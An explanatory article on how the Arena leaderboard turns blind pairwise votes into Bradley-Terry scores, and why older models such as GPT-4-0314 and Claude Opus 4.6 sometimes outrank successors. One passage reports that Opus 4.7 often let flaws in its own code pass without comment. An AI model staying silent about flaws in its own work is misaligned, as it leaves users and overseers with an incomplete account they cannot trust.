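# Why human preference leaderboards can rank older language models above newer ones, and what such rankings measure

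## How blind votes become a ranking

Arena is a public website that ranks language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It sometimes ranks an older model above the same developer's successor to it, even when the newer model scores higher on tests of mathematics, coding or knowledge. The meaning of such a result depends a good deal on how Arena turns individual votes into a score.

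The site grew out of a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under a research group called LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the site's method, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The project moved to its own website that September (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). It was called LMArena for a time, then renamed itself Arena in January 2026. On November 22, 2026, its text ranking listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across all its services, including rankings for images, video and code. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories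 and other firms (LMArena, 2026), so its customers include the kind of company whose products it ranks.

### One battle

Suppose a user wants help wording a complaint to a landlord. Arena supplies no prompts, so she writes her own, and two unnamed models answer side by side. If she can't choose, she can keep chatting with both until she prefers one. She then votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Arena reveals the names right after the vote and draws a new pair of models for her next request. Only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from the mode in which users pick the two models themselves are also excluded.

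A user could unblind the vote by asking a model its name, so Arena runs a classifier over the conversations and discards those in which the user tries to extract the model's identity. These account for less than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena also removes some of the most frequently repeated prompts, which eliminates around a tenth of all votes.

Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one model. Arena turns 10% of these chats into battles between two models drawn at random. These battles begin in the middle of a conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests. Users can skip the vote, but Arena discards the battles they skip, so every battle that counts has a winner. Arena found that people voting in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that models did better when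 a model from the same developer had written the earlier replies. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

### From votes to strengths

What comes out of all this is a long list of who met whom and who won. To turn the list into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. It gives each competitor one number, a strength, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

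P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. The formula uses only the difference between them, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. The 10 and the 400 come from chess and only set the size of a point.

A lead of a few points on this scale means that the higher model should win only slightly more than half of its battles against the lower one. The expected win rate is 50.7% for a 5-point lead, 51.4% for 10 points, 57.1% for 50 points and 64.0% for 100 points. On November 22, 2026, the top two text models were 7 points apart, so the first should win 51 of every 100 battles against the second.

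A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Ties are common enough that leaving them out of Arena's text ranking cuts the leading models' vote totals by about a quarter. If a quarter of battles end in ties, a 100-point lead means the stronger model wins about 51% outright, loses about 24% and ties the rest. Counting ties also narrows the gaps between scores. In one pair of Arena's tables, first and tenth place are 29 points apart with ties and 36 without.

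Arena finds the ratings by maximum likelihood. For any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the ratings account for the votes. A computer adjusts all the ratings together until this product is as large as possible. Each model's predicted number of wins across all its battles then equals its actual number. Two models that have never been paired still get comparable scores through the opponents they have in common. The default text ranking also adjusts for the length and formatting of answers by adding terms for them to the same fit.

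### Why Arena gave up Elo

Until December 2023 the site used Elo, the rating system used by chess federations. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but updates the ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted result), where K is a chosen constant. With K at 32, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points to a player's rating. The latest games therefore count most, and the same games in a different order give different ratings.

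Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because they improve with practice and decline with age. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gave two reasons why Elo suits language models badly. Most models do not change after release, so an early vote is as informative as a late one. Arena also has the complete record of every battle, whereas a chess federation needs a rule it can apply as results arrive. The Elo ratings had been so unstable that LMSYS was already shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders to steady them, but the resulting confidence intervals were too wide. Switching to Bradley-Terry narrowed the intervals and barely changed the average ratings or the order of the models.

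This method assumes that each model's strength stays fixed and that one number is enough to describe it. But LMSYS acknowledged that developers can alter models running on their own servers without telling anyone, and from then on it rated dated versions of such models separately where it could.

### A cycle that one number cannot represent

Ranking models by a single number can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Voters compare each pair of three models, Old, New and Rival, 100 times, with no ties.

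| Pair | Orderly votes | Fitted prediction | Cyclic votes | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New v Old | 64–36 | 64–36 | 55–45 | 45–55 |
| Old v Rival | 57–43 | 57–43 | 70–30 | 60–40 |
| New v Rival | 70–30 | 70–30 | 45–55 | 55–45 |

For the orderly votes, the fit gives New a score of 148, Old 48 and Rival 0. These scores reproduce all three results to the nearest vote. Arena could have predicted the result between New and Rival well without holding any battles between them.

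In the cyclic votes, New beats Old, Old beats Rival and Rival beats New, as in rock, paper, scissors. This could happen if, say, Rival's answers had some quality that New's lacked and Old's matched. No set of three scores can match all three results. The fit gives Old 35, New 0 and Rival −35, because Old has the most wins (115, against 100 for New and 85 for Rival). This order gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairs. Old ranks above New even though voters who compared the two directly preferred New.

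The compromise also depends on how much each pair counts. If New and Old met 1,000 times at the same 55–45 rate, and the other pairs still met 100 times, New would come out about 25 points ahead of Old. Chiang and colleagues weight each battle inversely to how often Arena picks that pair, to estimate the scores models would get if every pair met equally often. This stops frequent pairings from dominating, but equal weighting is still a choice, and it makes a model's score reflect its results against the whole field, including opponents that few people would consider using.

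### Intervals and shared ranks

Each score carries a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the votes so far, usually at the 95% level. Arena's text ranking opened as follows in one snapshot:

| Place | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving its width takes four times as many votes. Under its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes. By the square-root rule, a model with only 1,000 votes would have an interval of about ±20.

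Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking each model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Arena now gives every model its own place in order of score and shows the uncertainty in a separate column, the rank spread. The best rank in the spread follows the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. The fourth model in the table has an interval from 1501 to 1513. Two models have intervals entirely above 1513, so its best possible rank is third.

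Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous standard. The first and fourth models count as tied because both spreads include third place, even though the lower limit of the first model's interval (1516) is above the upper limit of the fourth's (1513). The second and third models also count as tied, but if their errors are independent, the 11-point difference between them has a margin of only about ±8, so the second is probably stronger. The interval for the difference is a better test of whether one model is stronger than another, but the leaderboard does not show it.

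There are errors in the other direction too. A 95% interval misses its target one time in twenty, so in a list of 427 models about 21 should be off by more than their stated margin. For their formal ranks, Chiang and colleagues use wider intervals that hold for all models at once. They also recommend a way of computing intervals that stays valid when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the votes. In the cyclic example, though, such an interval would narrow around the compromise score of 35 as votes accumulated. Old's lead over New would look more certain, but the prediction for their direct meetings would still be wrong.

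### Why scores from different dates do not compare

Comparing ratings from different dates can mislead, because the level of the scale is a convention and can change. GPT-4 Turbo led LMSYS's table in December 2023 with a rating of 1217, and the leader in November 2026 had 1527. If the scale had stayed fixed, that 310-point gap would mean that the later model would win 86% of battles against the earlier one. But LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes a worked example on votes released in July 2025 in which the top model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets only 1124. That is lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 2023 rating, but the difference has no bearing on which model is better.

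The set of votes behind a score changes as well. Each new fit re-estimates every model, so an old model's score can shift because new opponents were added. Arena has also revised the procedure repeatedly. It changed the weighting in July 2025, added a filter for users with anomalous voting patterns that September, and rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026, which changed scores more for models with few votes. In May 2026 it began counting battles drawn from ordinary chats and retroactively added votes from the previous two months. An older model and its successor are therefore best compared using scores from the same published ranking.

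Even then, many of the older model's votes may date from before the newer one existed, so comparing the two relies on the assumption that each model's strength stays fixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested a similar assumption using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, following the same pairs over time. Voters grew harsher, with the share of "both are bad" votes on an unchanged pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet among the votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

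That is decent support for treating relative strengths as fixed, at least on average and over months, but weaker support for interpreting small gaps. The standard error on the trend was 0.13 percentage points a month, which leaves room for a drift of about three points over a year. Between evenly matched models, that is about 20 Arena points. Voters' growing harshness could matter too. Chen and colleagues found that the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that would otherwise have named a winner. Where a vote without a winner counts as half a win for each side, more such votes will pull the fitted scores of two unchanged models closer together.

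## Cases where an older model stands above its successor

An older model can rank above its successor because voters prefer its answers or because the comparison is flawed. Four checks help distinguish these cases. The two models should come from the same developer and belong to the same tier, since nobody expects a small, cheap model to beat last year's flagship. Both scores should come from the same day's ranking. Their confidence intervals should not overlap. The models should also have run at comparable reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Arena shows this setting beside the model's name, as "High", "xHigh" or "Max".

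Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference between the two models, so a case that fails the interval test remains open. Even when a case passes, the difference can be small. With a 20-point lead, for example, the older model should win only 53 of 100 battles.

These tests are fairly easy to apply because Arena has released every leaderboard it has published since May 2023 as a public dataset. Each entry lists its category and publication date, so anyone can compare two models on the same day and for the same kind of request, with or without the adjustment for length and formatting. The dataset sometimes lags behind the site. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a Gemini model in the site's top ten was missing from the data, and an Arena employee added it by hand.

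### GPT-4 in 2023

The first well-documented case involves two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4-0314 (March 14, 2023) and GPT-4-0613 (June 13). On June 27, the service through which Arena reached GPT-4 automatically switched from the March version to the June version, but LMSYS kept counting votes for both as votes for one model. When LMSYS separated them in December, the older version was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152.

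A 49-point gap means the March version should win 57 of 100 battles against its replacement. That is a large gap for two versions of one product, since only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in the text ranking on November 22, 2026.

LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Arena's users, their questions or their voting might have changed around July. The March version might have had an unfair advantage because it was never compared with models added after its removal. Or users might have preferred the March version. The second explanation is less obvious than the others because the fitted scores already adjust for the strength of a model's opponents. It could still hold if the added models happened to be good at something GPT-4 was bad at, because that would have lowered only the June version's score.

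To find out, LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where users compared it with newer models and the June version. After 1,000 new votes, its win rates had held up. With that many votes, the uncertainty is roughly 20 points either way, so the test could not measure the gap precisely, but it could show whether a 49-point lead had vanished. Because the new votes came from current users and included newer opponents, they are evidence against the first two explanations.

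GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, gives another reason to doubt that a change in the voters was responsible. It had a similar update that summer, and the newer version scored slightly higher than the older one, 1112 to 1106. A general shift in taste or prompts could explain both results only if it affected the two new versions quite differently.

Arena's November 2026 board still ranks the March version of GPT-4 above the June version, at 307th and 318th. In a table from the same month that leaves out ties, the two models at GPT-4's price, evidently these two, score 1202 ± 7 and 1187 ± 6. The intervals still don't overlap, but the gap has shrunk to 15 points, which corresponds to 52 wins in 100 for the March version. It is hard to say why the gap shrank, because the votes, the opponents and the scoring method have all changed since 2023.

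This case passes the four tests, but it is less puzzling than the later ones because it isn't clear that the June version was more capable. Some users had already complained that it did worse in certain domains, and LMSYS considered the question unsettled, so voters may have been reacting to a real decline.

### Two weaker cases from the same year

LMSYS also reported a "strange performance drop" for the next version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, released in November 2023. The model had over 5,000 votes by then, so a drop of more than about 10 points would have been hard to attribute to chance. LMSYS had no explanation at the time but hoped to investigate with new tools for analyzing prompts. The next version, released in January 2024, seems to have recovered much of the lost performance. In the 2026 table without ties, it scores 1111 ± 7 against 1080 ± 12 for the November version,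 a difference equivalent to 54 wins in 100 for the newer model.

There is less published evidence for another commonly cited case, Anthropic's early models, in which Claude 1 is said to rank above Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.0 above Claude 2.1. LMSYS's December 2023 table lists Claude 2.1 at 1118, only 6 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, but has no separate scores for Claude 1 or Claude 2.0. Arena has since dropped all three from its text ranking, so current votes can't be used to determine their order either. It makes sense to treat this case as plausible, but with no measured gap.

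### Claude Opus in 2026

The clearest recent case is Claude Opus, for a long time Anthropic's top line of models. Until early 2026, each new Opus scored higher than the one before. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a March 2026 copy of the ranking, lists Opus 4.1 at 1449, Opus 4.5 at 1474 and Opus 4.6 at 1502, all in the mode that lets the model reason before it answers. Each increase was at least 25 points, and Opus 4.6 ranked first.

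The climb then stopped. According to Arena's changelog, Opus 4.7 joined the text ranking in April, Opus 4.8 in June, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. The scores below come from Arena's November table, which excludes ties. The models were inferred from developer, price and number of votes. The last column shows the newer model's expected share of votes, excluding ties.

| Model | Joined in 2026 | Score | Gap to Opus 4.6 | Wins against Opus 4.6 |
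|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (High) | February | 1522 ± 4 | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 (High) | April | 1519 ± 5 | −3 | 49.6% |
| Opus 4.8 (High) | June | 1494 ± 5 | −28 | 46.0% |
| Opus 5 (Max) | July | 1503 ± 6 | −19 | 47.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (High) | September | 1526 ± 8 | +4 | 50.6% |

Opus 4.7 fails the interval test, so voters may like it slightly less than Opus 4.6 or slightly more. Opus 4.8 passes all four tests. Its interval ends at 1499, well below the 1518 where the interval for Opus 4.6 begins, and both models ran at High. Opus 4.8 scored closer to Opus 4.5, which has about 1485 in the same table, than to Opus 4.6.

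The case of Opus 5 is almost as clear. Its interval lies entirely below that of Opus 4.6, but its score is for the Max setting, so the two models did not run at the same effort. Arena also rates Opus 5 at High, and neither setting made the top fifteen in the main ranking of November 22. Opus 4.6 (High) had 1503 points that day and the fifteenth model had 1493, so the older model was at least 10 points ahead of Opus 5 at both settings.

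The inferred rows agree with the scores Arena published under the models' names. LLM Reference, a site that copies results from the public dataset, recorded the October 22 ranking with ties included. It lists Opus 4.8 (High) at 1481.5 (interval 1477.6 to 1485.3) and Opus 5 (Max) at 1490.9 (interval 1486.1 to 1495.6). Opus 4.6 (High) scored 1505 in Arena's September 20 ranking and 1503 in November. Scores from different days are only loosely comparable, but these put Opus 4.8 a little over 20 points below Opus 4.6. A 28-point gap calculated without ties should shrink to about that size when ties are included, because ties pull the scores together.

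### What Anthropic and others measured

These rankings do not match the models' results on capability tests. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it claimed improvements over Opus 4.7 across benchmarks and called the new model "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor". It also found Opus 4.8 around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but outside measurements were consistent with them. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the model led a prominent intelligence ranking for about a week, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it.

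Opus 5 has stronger independent evidence behind it. On the day of its release in July, it set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 30.2% and completed five public puzzle environments that no model had beaten before. Arena voters nevertheless preferred a model Anthropic had released about half a year earlier.

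Opus 4.6 was a capable model as well as a well-liked one. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that at launch it had the highest score of any model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. It also led the human preference rankings, where its successors placed below it even though they scored higher on benchmarks.

### Harder requests and software questions

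An older model can rank above its successors even on difficult requests. In June, a Reddit user looked at the English part of Arena's Hard Prompts category and found Opus 4.6 in first place, Opus 4.7 15 points behind and Opus 4.8 23 points behind, all in their "thinking" versions. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the category as containing requests that meet several criteria of difficulty, such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude 4.8 performance declines on hard prompt benchmark* relayed the user's post.

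Those gaps mean Opus 4.6 would win about 52 and 53 of every 100 battles. The post gave no intervals, but they must have been wide, because Hard Prompts includes only about a third of Arena's requests, the English part has fewer still, and Opus 4.8 had only just joined the ranking. The post's gap for Opus 4.8 fits the later overall scores well. Its gap for Opus 4.7 is much larger than the 2 or 3 points in the November rankings, which could mean that Opus 4.7 is weaker on hard English requests or only that the early votes were noisy. Either way, nothing in the post suggests that the newer models lead on difficult requests.

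Opus 5.5 seems to have narrowly ended the inversion. On November 22 it had 1507 points to Opus 4.6's 1503, which gives it an expected win rate of 50.6% against the older model. Its interval in October was about ±7 points, so it is still quite possible that Opus 4.6's true score is higher.

The order also depends on the category. In Arena's ranking for software and IT services requests from the same day, Opus 4.7 (High) scores 1540, Opus 4.6 (High) 1537 and Opus 5.5 (High) 1534. This category contains only a third of all votes, which would widen the interval for Opus 5.5 to about 12 points either way. The three scores are within 6 points of each other, so their order is very little evidence that Opus 5.5 is worse than the two older models at software questions.

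### Inversions that are mostly noise

The October 22 ranking contains two more such pairs. Claude Fable is a more expensive line that Anthropic sells above Opus, and Sol is a line of OpenAI models.

| Older model | Newer model | Gap | Wins for the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (High): 1503.3 (1499.1–1507.5) | Fable 5.1 (Max): 1503.2 (1497.3–1509.1) | 0.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh): 1485.1 (1480.9–1489.4) | GPT-6.1 Sol (Max): 1479.9 (1472.6–1487.3) | 5.2 | 50.7% |

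By November 22, Fable 5 had an Arena score of 1504, 2 points above both Fable 5.1 and the still newer Fable 5.2. A lead this small is weak evidence that voters prefer Fable 5, but the scores suggest that the two later releases brought no visible gain.

For the Sol models, the intervals overlap, and the uncertainty in the difference is about 8.5 points, compared with a gap of 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol had only 8,305 votes, a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's total. It is also not the immediate successor, since GPT-6 Sol came between them. In the November ranking for software requests, GPT-6.1 Sol is eleventh, while GPT-5.6 Sol is not in the top fifteen.

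Also, in both pairs, the newer model ran at Max effort and the older one at a lower setting. Neither pair therefore compares successive releases under the same conditions, whether or not extra effort wins votes.

### Other cases at OpenAI

Three more pairs from OpenAI have received less attention than the Opus models, although the intervals within each pair clearly do not overlap. The first two rows of this table again use Arena's November scores without ties and match the models by price and rank. The third row uses CodeSOTA's copy of the ranking from March 2026.

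| Older model | Newer model | Gap | Wins for the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024: 1305 ± 6 | GPT-4o, August 2024: 1286 ± 7 | 19 | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (High): 1459 ± 5 | GPT-5.2 (High): about 1434 ± 5 | 25 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 chat: 1482 ± 6 | GPT-5.3 chat: 1464 ± 7 | 18 | 52.6% |

In the first pair, the August version of GPT-4o cost users half as much per word of input and a third less for output than the older version. OpenAI may also have made the model cheaper to run, which would somewhat weaken the idea that both versions belong to the same tier.

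GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 make a better comparison. Both ran at the High setting, and GPT-5.1 has consistently ranked higher. In March, GPT-5.1 was in 20th place with 1455 points, while GPT-5.2 was outside the top thirty and so had no more than 1447. In November, they were in 79th and 108th place in Arena's main ranking.

The third pair consists of models that OpenAI labels for chat. Here too, the newer version scored below the older one in the same tier on the same day. The gap was 18 points, and the newer version had about 8,900 votes, enough to make the gap hard to dismiss. This pair differs from the much better-known dispute over GPT-4o and GPT-5 because those two models differ in more than their release date.

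### How often the newer model wins

A rough count suggests that inversions are the exception, despite the number of examples above. Arena's November 22 ranking still lists most of the older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so successive releases can be compared. The count covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 through GPT-4o, and GPT-5 at high effort; Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet without extended reasoning; and Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, all up to the end of 2025. The newer model ranks higher in 20 of the 25 steps between listed models.

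The five exceptions are the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only barely an exception, at three places and about one point below its predecessor. Some of the 20 models that rank above their predecessors do so by similarly small margins. For example, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo is one place above the November 2023 version.

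Different choices about what to count would change the share somewhat. Adding the Opus models of 2026 would lower it a little, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each rank below the version before them, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each rank above it. The count also compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, so Opus 5 would count as a success even though it ranks below Opus 4.6.

Google's Gemini Flash and Meta's Muse Spark lines ranked in the expected order, newer above older, during the months when Opus did not. On October 22, Gemini 3.6 Flash had 1483.0 points, Gemini 3.7 Flash 1489.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1495.7, all at High. The differences between consecutive versions are too small to be certain about, but the intervals of 3.6 and 3.8 don't overlap. Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 had 1489.9, 1491.4 and 1495.6 points. Whatever held back the newer Opus models on Arena therefore didn't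 affect every new model that entered the ranking that summer.

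## Rank reversals that come from sampling and procedure

A leaderboard can rank a new model below its predecessor even when voters prefer the new one. The simplest cause is too few votes. If the newer model is truly 5 points stronger and each model has 1,000 votes, chance will put the older one ahead about 37% of the time. With 20,000 votes each, that falls to about 8%. A true difference of 20 points is reversed about 10% of the time with 1,000 votes each and almost never with 20,000. These figures leave out ties and assume that the errors in the two scores are independent.

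### Two votes out of 57,477

When two scores are very close, a handful of votes can decide the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) searched public voting data for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

Testing the removal of every combination of votes is impractical, because a set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs, and each pair would need a new fit of the scores. The method instead fits the Bradley-Terry model once and uses that fit to estimate how far removing each vote would move the gap between two models. Removing surprising results moves the gap most. If the fit gave a model a 95% chance of winning and it lost, removing that vote raises its score roughly twice as much as removing a loss in an even match. The method starts with the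 two models whose scores are closest, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fits the scores again. This second fit confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method can miss some reversals because votes that look unimportant individually can matter together.

Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The two models competing for first place were successive previews of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4-1106-preview from November 2023 and GPT-4-0125-preview from January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which one led originally, but it must have been the older model, because both removed votes were losses by the January version and removing them could only have helped it.

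One of the two voters had asked how to package Python classes for installation, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Both preferred a small open model's answer to GPT-4's, although the small model ranked far lower. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, but any large set of votes contains upsets, and discarding only the two that lowered one model's score would be wrong.

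More likely, the two previews were practically tied. For a model with 1,000 battles against well-matched opponents, removing one big upset loss adds about two-thirds of a point to its score, so two votes can close only a tiny gap. On Arena's November 2026 board, the January version is one place ahead.

Huang and colleagues ran the same search on other collections of votes:

| Collection | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
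|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

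MT-bench is a set of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and careful questions make its ranking more robust. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so its leader has fewer close rivals. When they took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required 38 votes instead of two. Rankings based on professional basketball results, where careless voting can't be a cause, were about as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, with 17 of 109,892 games enough to change the top team.

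Removing votes at random changes rankings less than removing carefully chosen ones. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, and the leader kept its place in 77 of those trials. In every other collection, the leader kept its place in all 100. Rankings were also more stable when models with overlapping confidence intervals could share first place, but removing 29 carefully chosen votes was still enough to change which models shared it.

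### Publishing the best of many variants

Chance is as likely to help the newer model as the older one, but it becomes a bias when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. Arena also has an interest in the dispute.

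The study combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 64 private models from ten providers, including 27 from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so individual attributions could be wrong. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 variants before publishing one, which ranked second.

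Arena denied having an unstated policy or favoring large companies. It said it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also confirmed that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. The Decoder reported that Arena's team considers testing several variants a legitimate way to find the one users like best. Both sides therefore agree that developers can test several variants and leave most of the scores unpublished, but they disagree about how much this raises the published score.

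Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model and publishes only the highest score. The copies are equally strong, but their measured scores differ by chance. The table shows how far the published score should exceed the model's true strength on average.

| Copies tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
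| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own estimate, about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, is close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger but inconsistent gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 for twenty in the main text. Arena objected that those numbers depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. This is a good objection, because gaining 100 points from ten variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and with 3,000 votes chance produces a standard deviation of only about 6.

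The variants could differ that much in real quality, but then the developer would mostly be choosing a better model, which is sensible. The published score probably reflects both chance and real quality. If the two vary by about the same amount, roughly half of the winner's advantage is real.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlapped. A 17-point difference between identical models is unremarkable with so few votes, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is slightly larger than chance usually produces, so one version may really have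 been better.

The excess fades as the published model collects new votes. If 1,000 votes produced an excess of 17 points, 1,000 new votes will roughly halve it, and 9,000 will reduce it to less than 2. An older model therefore keeps an inflated score only if it stops appearing in battles early. For example, a model with a true strength of 1500 might enter at 1517 as the best of ten. Its successor enters without selection at its true strength of 1510. If the older model has left the site by then, it stays 7 points ahead. If it stays for 9,000 more battles, its score falls below 1502 and the successor leads by about 8.

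Private testing can push an older model above a newer one only if the developer chose more selectively among variants of the older model. A company that tests ten variants before every release inflates each new model's score, and the latest model's score has had the least time to fall back. Private testing will therefore often inflate the newer model's score more.

### Old votes for retired models

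Once Arena stops showing a model, its score depends on the requests people made before then. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Under the policy at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models. The policy also listed the availability of better models at the same or a lower price as a reason for retirement, but did not make clear whether one condition was enough. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

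In the battles that Singh and colleagues analyzed, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The invented example below shows how such a change can reverse a ranking. Both models face the same rival, which has a score of 0, but Old is retired before the requests change.

| Model | English requests | Wins in English | Wins in other languages | All wins | Score |
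|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% | 42 |
| New | 50% | 62% | 42% | 52% | 14 |

New does better than Old both in English and in other languages, but Old leads by 28 points because it was tested mostly on English requests, on which both models do well against this rival. If both had been tested on the later mixture of requests, New would have led by 14 points.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the common task changing halfway through. When one model retired before the change, the final order of the four differed from the order when all four stayed. The simulation gave the models very uneven abilities, with one winning 90% of its battles against another on the first task and 20% on the second. Successive versions of a model usually have more similar strengths, and Chen and colleagues found no trend in the relative strength of unchanged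 pairs in 2024. Both suggest that the effect is usually modest.

A more serious problem would arise if so many models were retired that the remaining battles split into separate groups with no results connecting them. The Bradley-Terry model could not then place the groups on one scale. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with seven simulated models, but it seems unlikely for successive models from a large developer, which usually share many opponents.

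### Unequal sampling

Some models appear in far more battles than others. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles they collected. The highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

Extra battles make a model's score more precise but do not by themselves raise it. A model shown ten times as often as another will have a confidence interval about a third as wide after the same number of days. If Arena rarely shows a new model, the model's score can stay too low or too high for longer. Sampling can also affect the order of models whose results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

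Frequent battles also give developers more prompts from users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data, Google 19.2%, 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. Arena objected that the 8.9% figure understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The study's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

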